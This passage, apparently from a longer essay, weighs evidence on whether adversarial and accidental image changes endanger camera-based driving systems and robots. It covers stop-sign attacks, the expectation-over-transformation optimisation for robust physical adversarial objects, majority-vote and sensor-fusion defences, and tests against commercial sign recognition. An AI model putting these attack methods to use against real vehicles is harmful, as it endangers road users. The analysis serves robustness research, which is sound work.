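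Evidence of real attacks is also thin. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases and found that some came from academics who meant no harm, and that others would not have achieved a real attacker's goals. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), about software that detects network intrusions, cites a finding of no concrete evidence that any real intruder has used gradients to evade detection. Successful attackers have little reason to publish their methods, so this is weak evidence that such attacks never happen, though better evidence that they aren't routine.

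How common attacks are determines whether a defence is worth its cost. If a share p of the pictures comes from an attacker, overall accuracy is

(1 − p) · ordinary accuracy + p · accuracy under attack

In Redgrave and Czajka's tests, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy from 92% to 74% and raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 28%. It therefore improves overall accuracy only if attackers are present more than 18/(18 + 28), or 39%, of the time. In another comparison, which Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, one defence is worth using when attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time, and a second is never the best choice. These thresholds apply if all errors are equally harmful. If errors under attack do more harm, a defence is worthwhile even when attackers are present less often.

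The objection is strongest against the one-pixel edit, which an attacker has to choose. It doesn't remove the problem of accidental changes. A bent camera bracket can rotate the image and a sunset can shift its hues without any attacker, and the second premise requires only that such changes can happen.

### The dispute over moving cameras

Another objection is that a harmful image may exist for only an instant, because an agent's camera moves. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) tested this with stop signs in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They computed noise that made YOLO, a network that locates objects in a picture, miss the sign, then printed the altered signs on office paper and photographed them from two distances. With their iterative attack, YOLO found 29% of the altered signs at half a metre, compared with 65% of unaltered ones. At one and a half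 metres, it found 27% and 28%, so the attack had almost no effect. They attribute this to the camera's fixed resolution, which loses the fine pattern as the camera moves away.

They also attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misidentified the altered signs. It labelled one as a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in the rest.

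The effect of distance was less uniform than the paper's title suggests. Noise computed to fool a separate sign classifier was coarser, and one version worked better from further away, lowering the recognition rate from 67% to 47% at half a metre and from 30% to 7% at one and a half metres. Lu and colleagues asked whether someone could make a pattern that worked from most viewpoints.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, soon did. Earlier attacks computed a pattern for one view. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for a pattern x′ that works on average over many views:

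maximise the average over t of [ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here x is the original surface pattern, y is the wrong label the attacker wants, and t is a random view, with its own angle, distance, lighting and camera noise. P is the probability the network assigns to y. The second term keeps the object looking like the original. In it, d is the colour difference between the two patterns as seen in that view, and λ sets the term's weight. At each step the program draws new views, calculates how to change the pattern to improve the average, and adjusts the pattern slightly.

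Researchers 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with patterns designed to make a network classify them as a rifle and an espresso. They photographed each object 100 times from different positions. The network classified the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs, as some other wrong object in 16, and correctly in 2. It classified the baseball as an espresso in 59, as something else wrong in 31, and correctly in 10. It had classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

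This showed that such objects can exist but left open whether they threaten cars. The attackers had full access to the network, which only had to classify an object, not find it in a street scene. Their furthest camera distance was only 1.2 times the nearest, while a car that sees a sign at 45 metres and again at 4 covers a factor of eleven. In December 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, by Lu, Sibai and Fabry, who also co-wrote the stop-sign paper, reported physical objects that fooled two detectors. The attacks needed large changes to the objects' appearance, so the result is little evidence about whether small changes would work.

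Both sides studied patterns that someone had computed. Camera movement offers less protection against the tilt from a bent bracket or the tint from a coloured lamp, because these stay in the picture as the camera moves.

### Majority votes over five frames

Lu and colleagues suggested that a car should take a rolling majority vote over its recent frames. This is a serious objection to the third premise, because a vote can remove most errors if they are independent. Suppose the network misreads each frame with probability p. The chance that at least three of five frames are wrong is

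10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For p = 10%, the three terms are 0.81%, 0.045% and 0.001%, so the vote is wrong about 0.9% of the time.

Now suppose a steady tilt or tint causes the errors, so that the network misreads all five frames in 10% of scenes and none in the rest. Each frame still has a 10% chance of being wrong, and so does the vote, whether it covers five frames or 500.

Real errors are probably a mixture of independent errors and errors shared across frames. If a steady cause makes the classifier get every frame wrong in 5% of scenes, and the rest of the 10% error rate is independent, the vote is wrong about 5.1% of the time, because voting removes nearly all the independent errors but none of the shared ones. Lu and colleagues observed that their detector's ordinary errors were "quite random" while adversarial effects were "quite consistent", which suggests that their vote would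 work least well against adversarial attacks.

One-pixel shifts are the most common of these changes, but the errors they cause are probably also the easiest to correct by majority vote over several frames, because a shaking camera shifts each frame differently.

Several cameras can outvote a wrong answer if their errors are independent. If three cameras each err 10% of the time, two or more will be wrong at once only 2.8% of the time. But if the cameras share one network and one coloured lamp lights the scene, they may all fail together. A slope likewise tilts every camera on the vehicle, while a bent bracket tilts only one.

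Different kinds of sensor give better protection because they share fewer causes of error. A laser scanner supplies its own light, so a coloured lamp hardly affects its distance measurements. But the scanner can't tell a red traffic light from a green one, so it can't correct an error about the colour.

### Corrections in driving systems

In tests of complete driving systems, many attacks that fool the network fail to change what the car does. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured how often detectors missed altered stop signs, then simulated a car whose detector missed signs at those rates. The most effective attack hid the sign in 71% of frames on average, yet the car never ran a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour. The attacks were weak at the distances where the car needed to detect the sign. At 30 miles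 per hour the car needs about 15 metres to stop, and under one attack the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, after which the tracking program kept it in memory.

This is good evidence against assuming that a detector's error rate carries over to the car. It doesn't show that cars are safe, because an attack redesigned to account for the rest of the system raised the rate of violations by around 70 percentage points. The simulation also dropped detections at random within each range of distances, so it treated errors in successive frames as independent. A steady tint could cause longer runs of misses, which are harder for a tracker to bridge.

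Memory makes a traffic sign harder to hide but easier to fake. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found that commercial sign-recognition systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. Hiding a sign therefore requires success at every moment when the system could detect it, while faking one requires success only once. Suppose there are 20 such moments with independent outcomes. An attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each moment has a 12% chance of hiding it at all 20. An attack with a 10% chance of faking a sign at each moment has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

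Researchers tried to hide signs from four commercial car models, using 30 combinations of attack, sign and car. Twenty-eight had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. But some attacks worked every time on particular systems, so the low average doesn't show that any particular car is safe.

Other parts of a driving system can override the network. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested three driving programs from a public competition by placing printed patterns in a simulated town. Patterns designed to stop the car worked on all three. Patterns designed to steer the car out of its lane, tested on two of the programs (TCP and NEAT), misled both networks, but the cars stayed in their lanes.

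Both programs have a rule that ignores the network's planned path if it points too far from the next point on the GPS route. When Wong and colleagues switched off this rule, the attack made TCP leave its lane. NEAT still followed the road, probably because its controller, which turns the planned path into steering commands, smoothed out the error. The rule works because GPS and the camera don't share errors. It doesn't help against a false stop, because a GPS route doesn't show whether something is blocking the road.

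The third premise therefore often fails for steering and for hidden signs, but holds more often for false alarms and for errors that persist. It also held for many of the robot policies in *LIBERO-Plus*, whose success rates fell sharply after a camera moved. A policy that turns images directly into arm movements may have no separate rule or map to correct its errors.

### Errors that cost a moment and errors that cannot be undone

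Many vision errors don't matter, because they leave the action unchanged. A car that mistakes a terrier for a spaniel should still brake. Even a wrong action may be harmless if the agent can correct it, as when a cleaning robot turns away from a shadow and comes back a minute later.

A wrong action can also make the next error more likely. *AD²* (2026), which tests simulated driving systems by attacking only their cameras, notes that errors can cascade in this way. When a car drifts towards the kerb, its cameras capture the road from an angle that may have been rare in its training.

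Suppose an agent takes two five-frame votes a second, each with the 0.9% error rate from the independent case. It makes about 62 wrong decisions an hour. If each one delays it by half a second, the agent loses about half a minute, which is tolerable for most work. Now suppose a recycling robot uses the same vote to decide which items go into a shredder, where mistakes can't be undone. Over 100 items, the chance of at least one wrong decision is 58%.

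Engineers can demand more evidence before an irreversible action. If the robot shreds an item only when all five frames agree, and the errors are independent, it shreds about one in 100,000 valuable items. It also hesitates more often, because all five frames are correct for only 59% of the items that it should shred. If a steady tint causes the errors, the robot still shreds 10% of the valuable items despite this rule. It would need evidence that the tint doesn't affect, such as the item's weight.

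An agent that is uncertain can look again from another position, but this helps only if the new view removes the cause of the error and the agent can use it. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models in July 2026 on 17 visual tasks, such as counting tangled loops. The best, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6% of the problems, while people averaged 96.1%. Newer models may do better, and counting loops differs greatly from checking whether a sign says "stop". But the results suggest that a capable language model may not make good use of a second look.

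### Being right every time

An agent that makes thousands of decisions needs a vision module that consistently gets easy things right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this in November 2026 with 544 questions that people find easy. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants.

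*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Those five averaged 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and across the variants, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with errors involving text and symbols.

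A model that scores well on single questions can still make errors that matter to an agent. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets through 20 judgments in a row without a mistake only 54% of the time. If the errors cluster on certain kinds of picture, more runs will be error-free, but the model will keep failing on those pictures, and asking again won't help.

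The exam probably overstates how often models fail at easy visual tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong in four tries. They also left out tools and multi-step tasks, so the scores don't include corrections an agent might make.

The exam supports the first premise for current models, because even the best still make visual errors that most people wouldn't. It is only indirect evidence about convolutional vision modules, since the leading models may not use them and a wrong answer can come from the language model. According to Faisal, the variants also change the wording, the objects or the layout, not the hue, the angle or a single pixel. A more direct test would ask an agent with a known convolutional encoder the same easy questions about tilted, tinted and shifted copies of each picture, and count the mistakes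 that affect its actions.
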